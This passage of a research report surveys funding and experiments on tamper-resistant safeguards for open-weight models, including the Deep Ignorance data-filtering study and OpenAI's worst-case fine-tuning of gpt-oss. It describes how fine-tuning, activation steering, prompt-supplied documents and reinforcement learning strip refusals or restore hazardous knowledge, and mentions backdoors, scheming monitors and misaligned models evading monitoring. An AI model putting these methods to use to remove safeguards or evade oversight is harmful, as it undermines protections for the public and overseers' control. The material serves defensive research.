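CSET also objected to the common assumption that monitoring is solved for closed models and impossible for open ones, and asked what developers can still do after publishing a model's weights. Several developers had adopted responsible scaling policies, which set out the precautions a company will take as its models become more capable. CSET said in a footnote that these companies did not plan to publish their models' weights, so the policies gave no guidance on when publishing is responsible. It wanted research to fill this gap. Without such guidance, even a developer with a working safeguard has no agreed way to tell whether it is strong enough to justify a release.

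Each project's lead researcher had to work at a university or nonprofit research organisation, in any country. This rule would have excluded Simon Lermen, who had no affiliation when he led the attack on the largest Llama 2 model. Projects could last up to two years, and institutions could take no more than 10% of a grant for overheads.

Applicants submitted a short outline in July, a month before the TAR paper appeared. Those who passed this stage submitted full proposals by September 6, and CSET planned to choose the winners by October 4. The Princeton retest of TAR came out in December, after CSET was due to decide. The call shows only what CSET was willing to consider, not whether any winning project dealt with tampering.

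According to Good Ventures' *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, Open Philanthropy had recommended a grant of $55 million over five years to launch the think tank CSET. That money was for CSET as a whole, so it doesn't establish who paid for the 2024 research grants.

### An industry fund asks for tamper resistance by name

The AI Safety Fund dates from October 2023. Its money came from philanthropic donors and from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the four founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page lists the donors as the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. Meta, whose Llama models were used in most of the tampering experiments, was not a founding member of the Forum.

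The Meridian Institute, a separate nonprofit, ran the fund at first. It told applicants that the fund was independent of its backers and that criticising them would not count against a proposal. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over running the fund.

The AI Safety Fund made its first grants in April 2024, to researchers it had approached, for developing ways to evaluate what advanced models can do and what risks they pose. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* states that money would go only to projects on deployed versions of state-of-the-art models. Measures to prevent harm were a priority for later rounds, which would be open to all applicants.

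The biosecurity call of November 2024, part of one of those later rounds, listed six suggested topics. Four were about measuring whether language models could help someone make or obtain a biological weapon, for instance by hiding the work from suppliers or troubleshooting a laboratory procedure. The other two were about protections inside the model.

One of these was unlearning. AI Safety Fund staff acknowledged that existing methods usually fail against adversarial prompts and fine-tuning, and asked for methods that resist both. For the other, "Tamper resistance for open-weight models", they asked researchers to develop models "with biosecurity guardrails that cannot be easily bypassed".

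That phrase sets no standard that a tester could apply, because it doesn't give the number of training steps a safeguard should withstand or the data and money an attacker should be assumed to have. A month later Qi and colleagues asked developers to state those details. Applicants to the fund had to choose their own standard, but they also had to explain how they would get feedback from other researchers and how outside scientists would validate their findings.

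The fund cited only one work on tamper resistance, the TAR paper. The Princeton retest appeared while the call was open, a few weeks before the January deadline, so applicants could take account of it. The TAR team scaled back its claim only after the deadline.

Another rule, which fitted this research badly, required projects to focus on frontier models, their applications or relevant tools such as software for designing biological molecules. The call linked to the Forum's definition of a frontier model as one that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least a year. TAR used a small Llama 3 model that was far from the strongest available in late 2024, so a literal reading of the rule would have excluded a similar project. The fund presumably meant the rule more loosely, since it gave TAR as an example of relevant work, but applicants could reasonably have been unsure.

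The fund also wanted results to be openly available, except for anything dangerous to publish. Openness makes tamper resistance easier for outsiders to test. The Princeton team could find the faults in TAR because its developers had released the protected models. If the developers had kept the weights private for safety, outsiders would have had to rebuild the models before attacking them.

The AI Safety Fund's planned grants were large enough for serious experiments, but projects could last no longer than a year, and the fund initially planned only eight to ten grants across biosecurity and cybersecurity combined. In its cybersecurity call, the AI Safety Fund (2024) asked for work including uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without an AI model.

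### The eleven projects the fund announced

The results came out on December 11, 2025, almost thirteen months after the biosecurity call opened. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names 11 recipients, who had received more than $5 million in total, an average of roughly $450,000 each. The fund chose them from over 100 proposals submitted in response to requests on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents, and synthetic content (text, images or other media that AI produces).

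| Recipient | Subject of the project, going by its title |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Monitors that catch scheming AI agents from their visible behaviour alone |
| California Institute of Technology | An AI system for detecting biological threats that mimic proteins |
| Institute for Decentralized AI | Decentralised ways to oversee networks of many AI agents |
| Faculty AI | Automatic adversarial testing for biological risks |
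| FAR.AI | Measuring the "safety-adversary gap" in language models |
| FutureHouse | Benchmarks for AI that designs experiments |
| Morgan State University | How well people do cybersecurity work when they have AI tools and when they don't |
| Nemesys Insights | A benchmark and an uplift study on "ICS", probably industrial control systems |
| SecureBio | Whether AI agents can carry out steps towards causing harm on a large scale |
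| University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Security risks from AI agents that can operate a computer |
| University of Toronto | How sanctions might regulate groups of language-model agents |

No title mentions tamper resistance, unlearning or open-weight models. Judging by the titles, seven of the projects measure or test things such as what agents can do or how much an AI tool helps a person. Three develop ways to detect threats or oversee AI systems, and one studies how groups of AI agents might enforce rules on each other.

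FAR.AI's project is the most likely to involve tampering, since it concerns the gap between safety measures and adversaries. But its title would fit adversaries who change a model's weights or ones who only write clever prompts. Other projects could include some work on fine-tuning that their titles don't mention.

Even so, the fund had asked for proposals on tamper-resistant models under a separate heading, and a year later it announced no project with that subject in its title. The Frontier Model Forum described the review as rigorous but didn't otherwise explain the selection. Perhaps few teams proposed such work, or the reviewers thought other proposals were stronger. The Forum plans to spend the rest of the fund on narrowly defined projects that address "urgent bottlenecks", but it doesn't specify which problems it means.

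### Unlearning in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, expected to give about $40 million over five months to technical research on AI safety, and more if it received enough good proposals. Applicants began with a 300-word description of their idea. Grants could pay for anything from credits to use a company's model to starting a new research organisation.

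Open Philanthropy starred eight of its 21 areas to show that it was especially eager to support them. It marked three others with a dagger to warn that proposals would face a high bar. Robust unlearning was among the ten with neither mark, while the other four areas in its group, on attacking and defending models, all had stars. Open Philanthropy also advised anyone choosing between areas to pick a starred one if possible, which would have steered a researcher with several interests away from unlearning.

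One starred area covered practical uses of white-box techniques, which examine or change a model's internal workings, and Open Philanthropy listed robust unlearning as a possible use. The summary of the 21 areas doesn't mention data filtering, tamper-resistant training or safeguards for open-weight models. Researchers could still have proposed them, since Open Philanthropy expected to fund some projects outside its categories. It also cautioned that the list reflected what its evaluators knew about and was not a ranking of the most important problems.

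Open Philanthropy's main stated reason for the programme was misalignment, the possibility that an AI system will pursue goals nobody gave it and harm people in the process. It described two situations. In one, companies and governments widely deploy AI agents of roughly human ability, some of which have developed goals that conflict with their users' wishes. In the other, AI systems become far more capable than people, and today's methods of supervising them stop working. Neither situation involves a person who deliberately alters a model, which is mostly what durable safeguards defend against.

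Both concerns appear in Open Philanthropy's more detailed guide for applicants, *TAIS RFP* (2025), where TAIS stands for technical AI safety. The guide gives two reasons to study unlearning. A developer might remove a model's knowledge of virology so that it could not help someone build a biological weapon, or remove its knowledge of how AI companies monitor their systems so that a misaligned model would find it harder to evade monitoring. A successful method could serve both purposes, but only removing the virology knowledge protects against a human attacker.

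### How Open Philanthropy wanted unlearning tested

The funder believed that existing methods "utterly fail" to remove information from a model. It cited three studies, including the one by Łucki and colleagues. To be eligible, a project had to judge its method by whether the information stayed lost when an attacker had the weights. Open Philanthropy preferred a particular test for this, which came from a paper by Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger:

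1. Researchers apply the unlearning method to a model, aiming to remove a set of facts.
2. They divide the facts into two parts and give one part to a team of attackers, along with the model's weights.
3. The attackers try by any means to restore the model's performance on the other part, whose facts they haven't seen.
4. If they succeed, the method had not removed those facts from the weights.

Suppose a developer tries to erase 100 unrelated facts from a model. Attackers then train the model on 80 of them, and it correctly answers questions about the other 20. The 80 facts could not have taught it the 20, so the 20 must still have been in the weights. This reasoning holds only if the facts are unrelated, because otherwise the model might work out one from another.

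The Princeton team had used similar reasoning when it fine-tuned protected models on harmless text and saw hazardous knowledge return. Both tests avoid an ambiguity in the usual attack, which trains a model directly on dangerous material. If its score then rises, the model may have recovered old knowledge or learned new facts from the attacker's data.

For an open-weight release, though, this test leaves out the realistic danger that an attacker may have documents containing the deleted facts and use them to retrain the model. A method could delete everything it was supposed to, pass the test, and still do little to slow that attacker down. TAR aimed to slow this relearning, which the test does not measure. Open Philanthropy chose its definition partly because it was considering a different threat, the theft of a company's private weights. A thief and someone who downloads a model have the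 same access, so the research is useful in both cases, but a developer planning to publish a model would also need to know how quickly users could teach it the removed subject again.

A model that never encountered any of the facts should also pass the test, because attackers would have nothing to recover. In effect, Open Philanthropy was asking for an unlearning method that works as well as perfectly filtering the facts out of the training data.

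It also suggested applying unlearning to facts that appeared in no training document but that a model had inferred by combining others. Even perfect filtering of individual documents would not reliably prevent such inferences, so a developer who discovered one afterwards would need a way to remove it.

The funder also proposed tests of methods that neither Deeb and Roger nor the Łucki team had covered, including one by Tamirisa and colleagues, the team behind TAR. This work would have continued the kind of retesting that the Princeton and Google team had just done. The funder also suggested using interpretability, the study of what a model's internal numbers represent, to find and remove knowledge more precisely.

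### Starred areas that came close

Two of Open Philanthropy's favourite areas dealt with problems related to tampering. One was the search for alternatives to adversarial training, which teaches a model to behave well on inputs designed to make it misbehave. Projects had to improve a single model's worst behaviour without relying on other systems to monitor it. Safeguards for open-weight models also have to work without a monitor, because users can switch it off.

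But the attackers in this area worked through the model's inputs. One suggested project was to build a model that never helps anyone make a bomb. Such a model could refuse every prompt asking for that help and still lose the protection if outsiders briefly fine-tuned it, as the attacks of 2023 had shown for ordinary refusals.

The other was the study of backdoors, behaviours that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger. Attackers in these experiments had full control of the weights. They tried to plant harmful behaviour that would survive later safety training and, ideally, countermeasures designed specifically to remove it.

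Backdoor research studies which bad behaviours survive training by a well-meaning developer. This is almost the reverse of building a durable safeguard, which is meant to preserve good behaviour when an attacker trains the model. Both require understanding why further training erases some things a model has learned but not others, so findings in one area might help the other. But a funder could support a lot of backdoor research without producing any protected open-weight models.

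The awards from this call are hard to match to any of its 21 areas. One university announced in September 2025 that the computer scientist Huan Sun had won two of them. The notice, which appears in Granted AI's *AI safety research attracts funding from Open Philanthropy* (2025), describes the grants as a response to the risk of misaligned AI and does not link them to unlearning.

### An award for work on fine-tuning attacks

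The clearest example of a grant for work on durable safeguards came through FAR.AI's programme, which funds academics and independent researchers. FAR.AI has paid for these grants out of $12 million from Open Philanthropy. It accepted only people nominated by established experts because it lacked the staff to assess open applications, but it planned to invite public proposals later.

FAR.AI's page lists four grants. One went to Ashwinee Panda of the University of Maryland for "Securing Alignment", a project to make a model's safety training harder to defeat. The project addresses prompts that get around refusals, fine-tuning attacks, and prefilling, in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer. FAR.AI describes the work as spanning a model's whole life cycle, which could include protections added during training as well as afterwards. It doesn't give the amount of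 the grant or say whether the fine-tuning happens on a company's service or on downloaded weights.

Wenbo Guo of the University of California, Santa Barbara, received another grant for automated testing of alignment against threats during training and testing. The training threats could include harmful fine-tuning, although the grant description concentrates on agents that generate adversarial prompts. Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich is studying several other weaknesses, including poisoned training data and model stealing. The fourth grant went to Nicholas Tomlin of the University of California, Berkeley, to explain the decisions of systems that outplay people at games such as chess and Go.

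Nominating researchers helps in a small field because experts can recognise a promising person before the subject has a formal programme, but newcomers whom no established expert knows cannot apply.

### Britain's Challenge Fund

UK AISI opened its Challenge Fund to universities and nonprofits worldwide in March 2025. The institute wanted research on four security challenges and cited "bad actors attempting to bypass safeguards" as part of the reason. The phrase could equally describe someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model or someone who tricks a closed chatbot with a prompt. The AI Security Institute page lists no awards from the fund that would show which kind of work it chose.

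The £5 million would pay for 25 to 100 projects at £50,000 to £200,000 each. Applicants had to show that their research would not happen without the grant. Those who reached the second stage worked on their proposals with a member of the institute's staff. The institute also offered some projects extra money or computing power. It normally paid each month for work already done, once a project had met agreed milestones, so a research group needed enough money of its own to cover costs until the first payment.

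The UK AI Security Institute also supports a larger programme, the Alignment Project, whose total funding has reached £27 million with the help of outside partners, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The programme supports research on making AI systems follow human intentions and stay under human control. This aim differs from protecting a published model against its users, though individual projects could be relevant to both. The institute has also run its own experiments on durable safeguards, apart from these grants.

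### Why the programme totals can't be added up

The figures in the first table add up to far more than was spent on durable safeguards, because most of the money was for other subjects. The total also counts some money twice. FAR.AI's $12 million came from Open Philanthropy, so it appears once as a gift to FAR.AI and again as FAR.AI's awards to researchers.

Going through lists of individual grants is more reliable but misses work that the titles don't mention. Open Philanthropy's public list gives the recipient, amount and title of each grant. Its entries include $775,000 for the InterACT Lab at the University of California, Berkeley, and $1,557,000 for the operating expenses of a research organisation called Timaeus. Titles like these contain little detail about the experiments the grants paid for, so if a laboratory with general funding spends six months on unlearning, the list won't show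 it.

Funding for individual researchers is just as hard to classify by subject. Peter Henderson's Open Philanthropy fellowship helped fund both *Self-Destructing Models* and the 2023 attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo, though no grant programme was dedicated to either.

Computing power adds a further difficulty, because a research group may receive it without a cash grant, as Lermen and colleagues and the TAR team did from the Center for AI Safety. Open Philanthropy and UK AISI were willing to help with computing costs, which matter more for building defences than for attacking them. These costs can be highest for data filtering, since a proper test requires pretraining a model from scratch.

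## A government institute and a nonprofit test data filtering, 2025

Testing data filtering properly requires pretraining at least two models from scratch, one with the dangerous text and one without it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) did this with models of 6.9 billion weights, while other published studies from the same period used models with fewer than two billion. The researchers came from EleutherAI, a nonprofit that builds and studies open models, from UK AISI and from the University of Oxford. They posted the study in August 2025 and revised it in February 2026.

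Their filtered models knew less about hazardous biology than an unfiltered one, and long training on the missing subject did not fully close the gap. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. The filtered models could still use hazardous information that someone put in the prompt.

### How UK AISI came to work on open-weight models

UK AISI initially focused on testing what AI models can do. Around the time it opened its Challenge Fund in March 2025, it announced that it would do more to reduce the risks it was measuring. According to UK AISI's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, its Safeguards Analysis team had three problems to work on: the misuse of models that run on a company's own servers, attacks by third parties who might poison a model's training data or hide instructions in a web page it reads, and the misuse of open-weight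 models. The institute considered most of the usual protections infeasible for open-weight models, and hoped for new methods that would either prevent misuse or help society withstand it.

The team had already attacked an early version of Anthropic's filters, the fine-tuning services that companies offer to customers, and several unlearning methods. UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda* adds the aim of designing unlearning or data-filtering methods that remove one narrow harmful ability and leave the rest of the model intact. For open-weight models, the institute said it was still trying to understand "whether feasible solutions exist".

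The agenda omits the institute's work on biology and chemistry, and the institute says it can't publish all its methods and objectives because the work is sensitive. *Deep Ignorance* could be published in full because it used WMDP, the test whose questions stand in for dangerous knowledge.

### A keyword list and a classifier

The filter had to sort more than 400 million documents, so the team began with a keyword check that took very little compute. They had a Llama model pick out technical terms from 15,231 of the hazardous papers collected for WMDP, then check each term again. They kept a term only if hazardous papers accounted for at least 40% of its appearances in the labelled biology papers. This left 6,178 terms, and any document containing at least two of them counted as suspect.

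In a trial on labelled documents, the list caught 98% of the hazardous ones, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. This isn't surprising, since the terms included "bioinformatics" and "coronaviruses". For the second stage, the team trained a small language model, ModernBERT, as a classifier on nearly 200,000 labelled documents. It was applied only to documents the list had flagged, and it rejected any with an estimated chance of being hazardous above about 1%.

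Training had two phases. The models first learned from 500 billion tokens (words and word fragments) of web text, then from 50 billion more with a larger share of science and worked questions. The team concentrated on two versions of the filter:

- The strong filter used the keyword list alone throughout. It removed 8.4% of the documents from the first phase and 9.4% from the second.
- The weak filter used the keyword list alone in the first phase and added the classifier in the second, where this cut the loss to 5.0%.

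The filtered models were trained on a little of the remaining text twice, so that every model saw the same amount. The architecture and settings were also identical, so any difference in the results should come from the missing documents.

O'Brien and colleagues estimated the computing needed to train one model as:

8.32 × 6.86 billion weights × 550 billion tokens ≈ 3.14 × 10²² operations

The most compute-intensive filter they built, which used both stages in both phases, needed 2.62 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.83% of that. The weak filter needed 0.61%. About half of the 2.62 × 10²⁰ operations went to generating extra examples to train the classifier.

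These percentages cover only GPU computing. They leave out the experts' work in labelling the papers. The team got those labels ready-made from WMDP, but a developer filtering another subject might have to pay for new ones. The figures also cover only the extra cost to someone who was going to train the model anyway. Outside researchers have to pay for the training too, which took about five days on 128 high-end GPUs for each of these models.

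### What the filtered models knew

Before measuring the result, the team had to fix the test. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on WMDP's biology questions, when random guessing should score 25%. Three other language models scored between 50% and 55% when they saw only the four answers and not the question. The team discarded the 405 questions that all three models answered correctly this way, which left 868. They also made a second test, in which the model never sees the four answers together and so can't compare them for clues. Researchers instead measure the probability the model assigns to each answer separately.

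All scores are percentages:

| Model | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, answers rated separately | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.0 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |

Filtered models scored about as well as guessing when they rated each answer separately, but on multiple choice they kept roughly half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. In a related experiment, O'Brien and colleagues suspected that models may learn tricks for answering multiple-choice questions, which could explain part of the remaining lead. They also tested whether the filtered models did worse simply because they were less used to exam questions. Extra training on about 99,000 harmless exam-style documents raised the scores of both the filtered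 and unfiltered models by two points.

The general scores barely fell, unlike those of the TAR models. The weak filter even raised the average, but most of the gain came from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage.

The unfiltered model scored only 52.8% on the original biology questions, as the team stopped training once it passed 50%. Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta chatbot of similar size trained on far more text, scored 72.4%. The experiment therefore doesn't establish how much knowledge a filter would remove from a stronger model, which might infer the missing material from related subjects.

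For comparison, the team added a defence called circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. Like RMU, the unlearning method published with WMDP, circuit breaking disrupts the model's activations on hazardous text, but it does so through small add-on matrices. A second version also trained the model against simulated attacks on its activations. Before any tampering, neither filtering nor circuit breaking was clearly better, because circuit breaking scored lower on the multiple-choice questions and filtering scored lower when the models rated each answer separately.

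The team left out TAR, which they considered compute-intensive and delicate. UK AISI and Oxford later described filtering as more than ten times as effective as earlier defences, a claim based on an experimental comparison with circuit breaking.

### Ten thousand steps of tampering

The team attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the WMDP papers, the source of the test's questions. The attack covered about 305 million tokens in 10,000 steps and took 17 hours on two GPUs. The team ran it four times on each model, twice changing all the weights and twice using low-rank adaptation, the method that had defeated TAR.

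Circuit breaking failed early, and the models that used it soon scored as well as the unfiltered model. The filtered models also improved but scored noticeably lower than the unfiltered model throughout.

In the accompanying blog post, *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI counts a filter as tamper-resistant if the model's score after the attack remains below the unfiltered baseline, so a filtered model can learn a fair amount during the attack and still pass. The nonprofit doesn't expect filtering to provide tamper-robustness, which it defines as protection against any amount of training on good data. The University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks* includes a stronger claim from Stephen Casper of UK AISI, who led the attacks. He says that the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training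 attempts". But the attack did teach the filtered models some of the missing material.

The number of steps also exaggerates the test's size compared with earlier ones. The longest attack in the Princeton retest of TAR had 1,000 steps, each using 64 examples. The new attack had ten times as many steps but used only 16 examples in each, so it was two and a half times as long counted in examples. O'Brien and colleagues plotted the average of the four runs, with a band for the spread, but not the worst run, which the Princeton team considered more important than the average.

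O'Brien and colleagues found stronger evidence that filtering keeps knowledge out when they fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the subject. The same kind of attack, which uses harmless data, had restored the hidden biology knowledge in TAR's model. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores did not rise. An attacker without hazardous documents would therefore gain little from fine-tuning a filtered model.

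One form of tampering did work. While the model read a question, the team altered its activations rather than its weights, using changes tuned on 32 other questions. Filtered models then did surprisingly well on multiple choice, but not when they rated each answer separately. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model protected it better against this attack and against prompts containing 16 worked examples.

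In practice, the protection that 10,000 steps gives depends more on the attacker's data than on computing. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a collection like WMDP's could cost tens of thousands of dollars. But the WMDP papers came from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research, so an attacker who wanted similar material would only need to select it. Truly dangerous instructions may be much harder to find.

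### Where filtering did not help

The team tested whether the filtered models could answer questions about material they had never learned if it was included in the prompt. They had Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of hazardous papers. The models answered each question once from memory and once with the abstract in the prompt. From memory, the filtered models did little better than guessing, but with the abstract they came close to the unfiltered model.

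This matters because many AI products now search the web and paste the results into the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues replied that a person with a search tool could read the same pages without a model's help. That is a fair answer when the text is plain, but less so when the reader needs help to understand it. Circuit breaking prevented models from using the abstracts, so the team recommended combining it with filtering. But when they fine-tuned a model and then gave it the abstracts, none of the defences worked, alone or combined.

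The team also tried teaching the models false information. They had Claude rewrite the hazardous papers with errors, subtle in one version and absurd in another, and added these to the second phase of training. Anthropic had reported success with a similar idea on a small scale. The team found no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and further training on the false papers often raised the filtered models' biology scores. They suspected that even wrong biology had made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better.

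Filtering may also work against only some kinds of harm. The team tested two small models from another group, one trained on text with toxic and harmful material removed. The filtered model resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than the unfiltered one and was much easier to mislead with examples in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a filter can keep out precise technical facts because they appear in relatively few documents. Rudeness, or a willingness to comply with a harmful request, doesn't depend on any particular set of facts. This is a hypothesis that fits a handful of text-only experiments on small models.

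### Who supplied the people, computers and data

Seven of the ten authors worked at UK AISI, and two of these, Xander Davies and Yarin Gal, also belonged to an Oxford research group. The other three, including Stella Biderman and Kyle O'Brien, were at EleutherAI. Biderman had the original idea for the study. O'Brien, who reassessed the method in 2026, built the filters, trained the models and repaired the test. Casper led the experiments on rival defences and the attacks. Biderman, Gal and Geoffrey Irving of UK AISI advised.

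All the pretraining ran under a $476,000 contract, but O'Brien and colleagues don't say who paid for it. EleutherAI developed the filters on GPUs donated by CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power. The tampering experiments ran on Isambard, a British computing cluster. ERA:AI, a fellowship programme in Cambridge, partly funded O'Brien. The labelled papers came from WMDP, and the web text came from an existing public collection.

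The team released its models and code but withheld the documents it had filtered out. EleutherAI invited other researchers to attack the models.

### UK AISI's advice to developers

Soon after the study appeared, UK AISI published *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, in which researchers on its safeguards team rated the available protections and called training data curation and full-access audits "two of the most important". They did not rank one above the other, and described their ratings as best guesses that later research could change.

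Data curation, which includes filtering, makes a model less dangerous to release. A full-access audit helps the developer decide whether to release the model at all. Testers receive the weights and try to bring out the worst the model can do, including by fine-tuning it on harmful data. Testing only the finished chatbot would miss what the model could do after tampering.

The researchers were less hopeful about tamper-resistant training, which they said attackers could undo in minutes with dozens of examples. They also covered measures outside the model, such as watermarks, staged releases and withdrawing a download to slow the model's spread. Their support for filtering rested largely on the institute's own study and a similar finding from Anthropic.

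The institute has also recruited for work on sexual imagery made with open models. Its research agenda had already named child sexual abuse material as an emerging concern. The job advertisement, UK AISI's *Research Scientist, Open Source Technical Safeguards*, also covers intimate images of adults made without their consent. The advertised post is in the Societal Resilience team, which studies AI's effects on people and society, not with the researchers who worked on *Deep Ignorance*.

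Despite the job title, most of the proposed projects would put the protection outside the model. People can adapt an image generator to produce abuse images by adding a small low-rank adaptation file. The new researcher would help hosting sites recognise such files and block them at upload. Other projects involve app stores and operating systems. The institute argues that this work belongs in government because it requires cooperation with the Home Office and Ofcom, which regulates online platforms. Blocking files on popular sites could make producing abuse images less convenient, but would not stop someone who already has the model and the file.

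### What other governments contributed

Singapore contributed mainly by bringing researchers together. It held a conference on April 26, 2025, and published the resulting research priorities on May 8, according to Singapore AISI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). More than 100 people from 11 countries took part. They included staff from UK AISI, the EU AI Office and the Japanese, Korean and Singaporean institutes, who all took part in a personal capacity.

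*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) described existing protections against tampering as very limited and often removable with dozens of training steps. It suggested research on changing how developers pretrain models and on teaching models harmless but false information about dangerous subjects. *Deep Ignorance* tested both approaches a few months later, and only the first worked. The *Singapore Consensus* reports no new experiments and treats tampering as one topic within robustness.

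The subject was much more prominent in the second edition, which followed a meeting in May 2026. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) made the safety of open-weight models one of three priorities that recent events had made critical. They estimated that these models were only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and noted that many cases of misuse involved open-weight models. They called data filtering "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release".

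That endorsement is not fully independent of the British study. Casper was one of the three lead writers of the 2026 edition and helped coordinate the writing of the first. More than 100 people contributed to the document, so it reflects more than his opinion, but it is not a second test of filtering.

Bengio and colleagues asked for more specific work than the first edition did. They wanted developers to share filters for weapons-related text, and to retrain their own models for harm before release to see what an attacker could achieve. They wanted image models to be unable to produce sexual abuse imagery, even after fine-tuning. Because prevention may fail once a model's weights are public, they put new emphasis on defences outside the model, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. The document sets priorities for researchers and funders, but it is not a policy and does not commit any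 government to paying for the work.

UK AISI is the only government body compared here with a documented experiment on durable safeguards. Singapore's institute seems to have focused its own testing on AI agents, the subject of its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Report* (2026). The EU AI Office had one staff member among the contributors to each edition of the Consensus, which shows an interest in the wider subject but not that the office ran tests. Neither list of contributors includes anyone from the American or Canadian government institutes, although researchers from universities and nonprofits in both countries took part. Absence from these lists is weak evidence about what an institute does internally, especially since even UK AISI keeps part of its work private.

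## What the frontier labs did and did not do, 2023 to 2025

In August 2025, two frontier labs published experiments directly relevant to durable safeguards. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible. Anthropic removed weapons-related text from a model's training data. Neither lab tried to train a finished model to resist tampering. OpenAI released gpt-oss because it judged that the model would add little to the risk of severe harm even with its refusals removed. Anthropic didn't test whether the effect of its data filtering would survive fine-tuning.

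### Safety frameworks written for private weights

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework, also known as a responsible scaling policy. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the three in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and listed the security of model weights among their shared themes. A plan to prevent the theft of weights offers little guidance to a company that intends to publish them. CSET had attributed this gap to the companies having no plans to open their models. That was true of Google's flagship Gemini models, but Google had released its first open-weight Gemma models a few months before the call.

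In May 2024, Google DeepMind warned in the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework that releasing a model's weights may let people remove any safeguards trained into the model or deployed with it. It gave this as a reason to guard the weights, not as a problem for researchers to solve.

The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) defines critical capability levels, at which a model could contribute to severe harm if the company took no precautions. A model that reaches one of the levels for misuse would normally need stronger protection against theft, but the company may still publish the model's weights if it decides that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks".

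Google DeepMind also expects to show that its safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Its examples are safety training, monitoring, account moderation, user verification, bug bounties and the patching of jailbreaks (prompts that get around refusals). Attackers can strip safety training out of published weights, and the other safeguards mostly depend on the company running the model itself. The list is only illustrative, but it omits data filtering, unlearning and tamper-resistant training. The company can also take rival models into account, since a release adds less risk if a similar model with weaker protections is already public. It revised the framework again in April 2026, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

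OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published four months before gpt-oss, was more specific. Under it, a decision to release a model's weights can trigger a new safety review, and testers should fine-tune such a model before judging what it can do. The framework sets a threshold called High for abilities that significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that crosses the threshold needs adequate safeguards before release.

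OpenAI describes three arguments it could make for those safeguards: that users can't get the dangerous ability out of the model, that the company will catch misuse in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. Publishing the weights rules out the second and third. For the first, OpenAI lists unlearning and data filtering as possible ways to erase dangerous knowledge, but most of the tests it suggests measure resistance to jailbreaks. A High model with public weights would therefore need a protection that withstands determined tampering, and nobody had developed one.

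OpenAI may relax this requirement if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must conclude that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

### Meta's Llama models

Meta's published safety testing of its Llama models focused on the models as released. Lermen and colleagues pointed out that the Llama 2 paper didn't discuss tampering.

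*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google and Meta both estimated the possible harm from their open models, including Meta's Llama 3, by reporting how often the models refused unsafe prompts. Wallace and colleagues work for OpenAI, a competitor, but they are right to object that a refusal rate describes a model before an attacker has changed it.

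Meta may have done more than it described in detail. UK AISI lists Meta, Google DeepMind and OpenAI among developers that have reported looking into filtering harmful text out of pretraining data, but says the methods and their effectiveness are not publicly known. By April 2025 Meta also had its own safety framework, which OpenAI says helped shape its own criteria for choosing which risks to track.

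### What OpenAI built into gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on August 5, 2025, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. The larger model has about 117 billion weights and took 2.1 million GPU-hours to train, but it fits on a single high-end GPU. OpenAI acknowledged in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that attackers could fine-tune the models to bypass refusals or cause harm, and that the company would then have no way to add protections or revoke access.

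OpenAI filtered the pretraining text for harmful content, especially hazardous biology, using filters it had built for GPT-4o to catch material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Later it trained the models to refuse unsafe requests and resist jailbreaks, but it reported no tamper-resistant training.

### How OpenAI attacked its own model

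Wallace and colleagues wanted to know the worst an attacker could do with gpt-oss-120b. They assumed the attacker was a skilled team with good training software, access to dangerous data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. This attacker had far more money than those in earlier studies.

The team first removed the model's refusals by using reinforcement learning to reward it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general abilities. The safety training was therefore no real obstacle to an attacker who could train the model this way.

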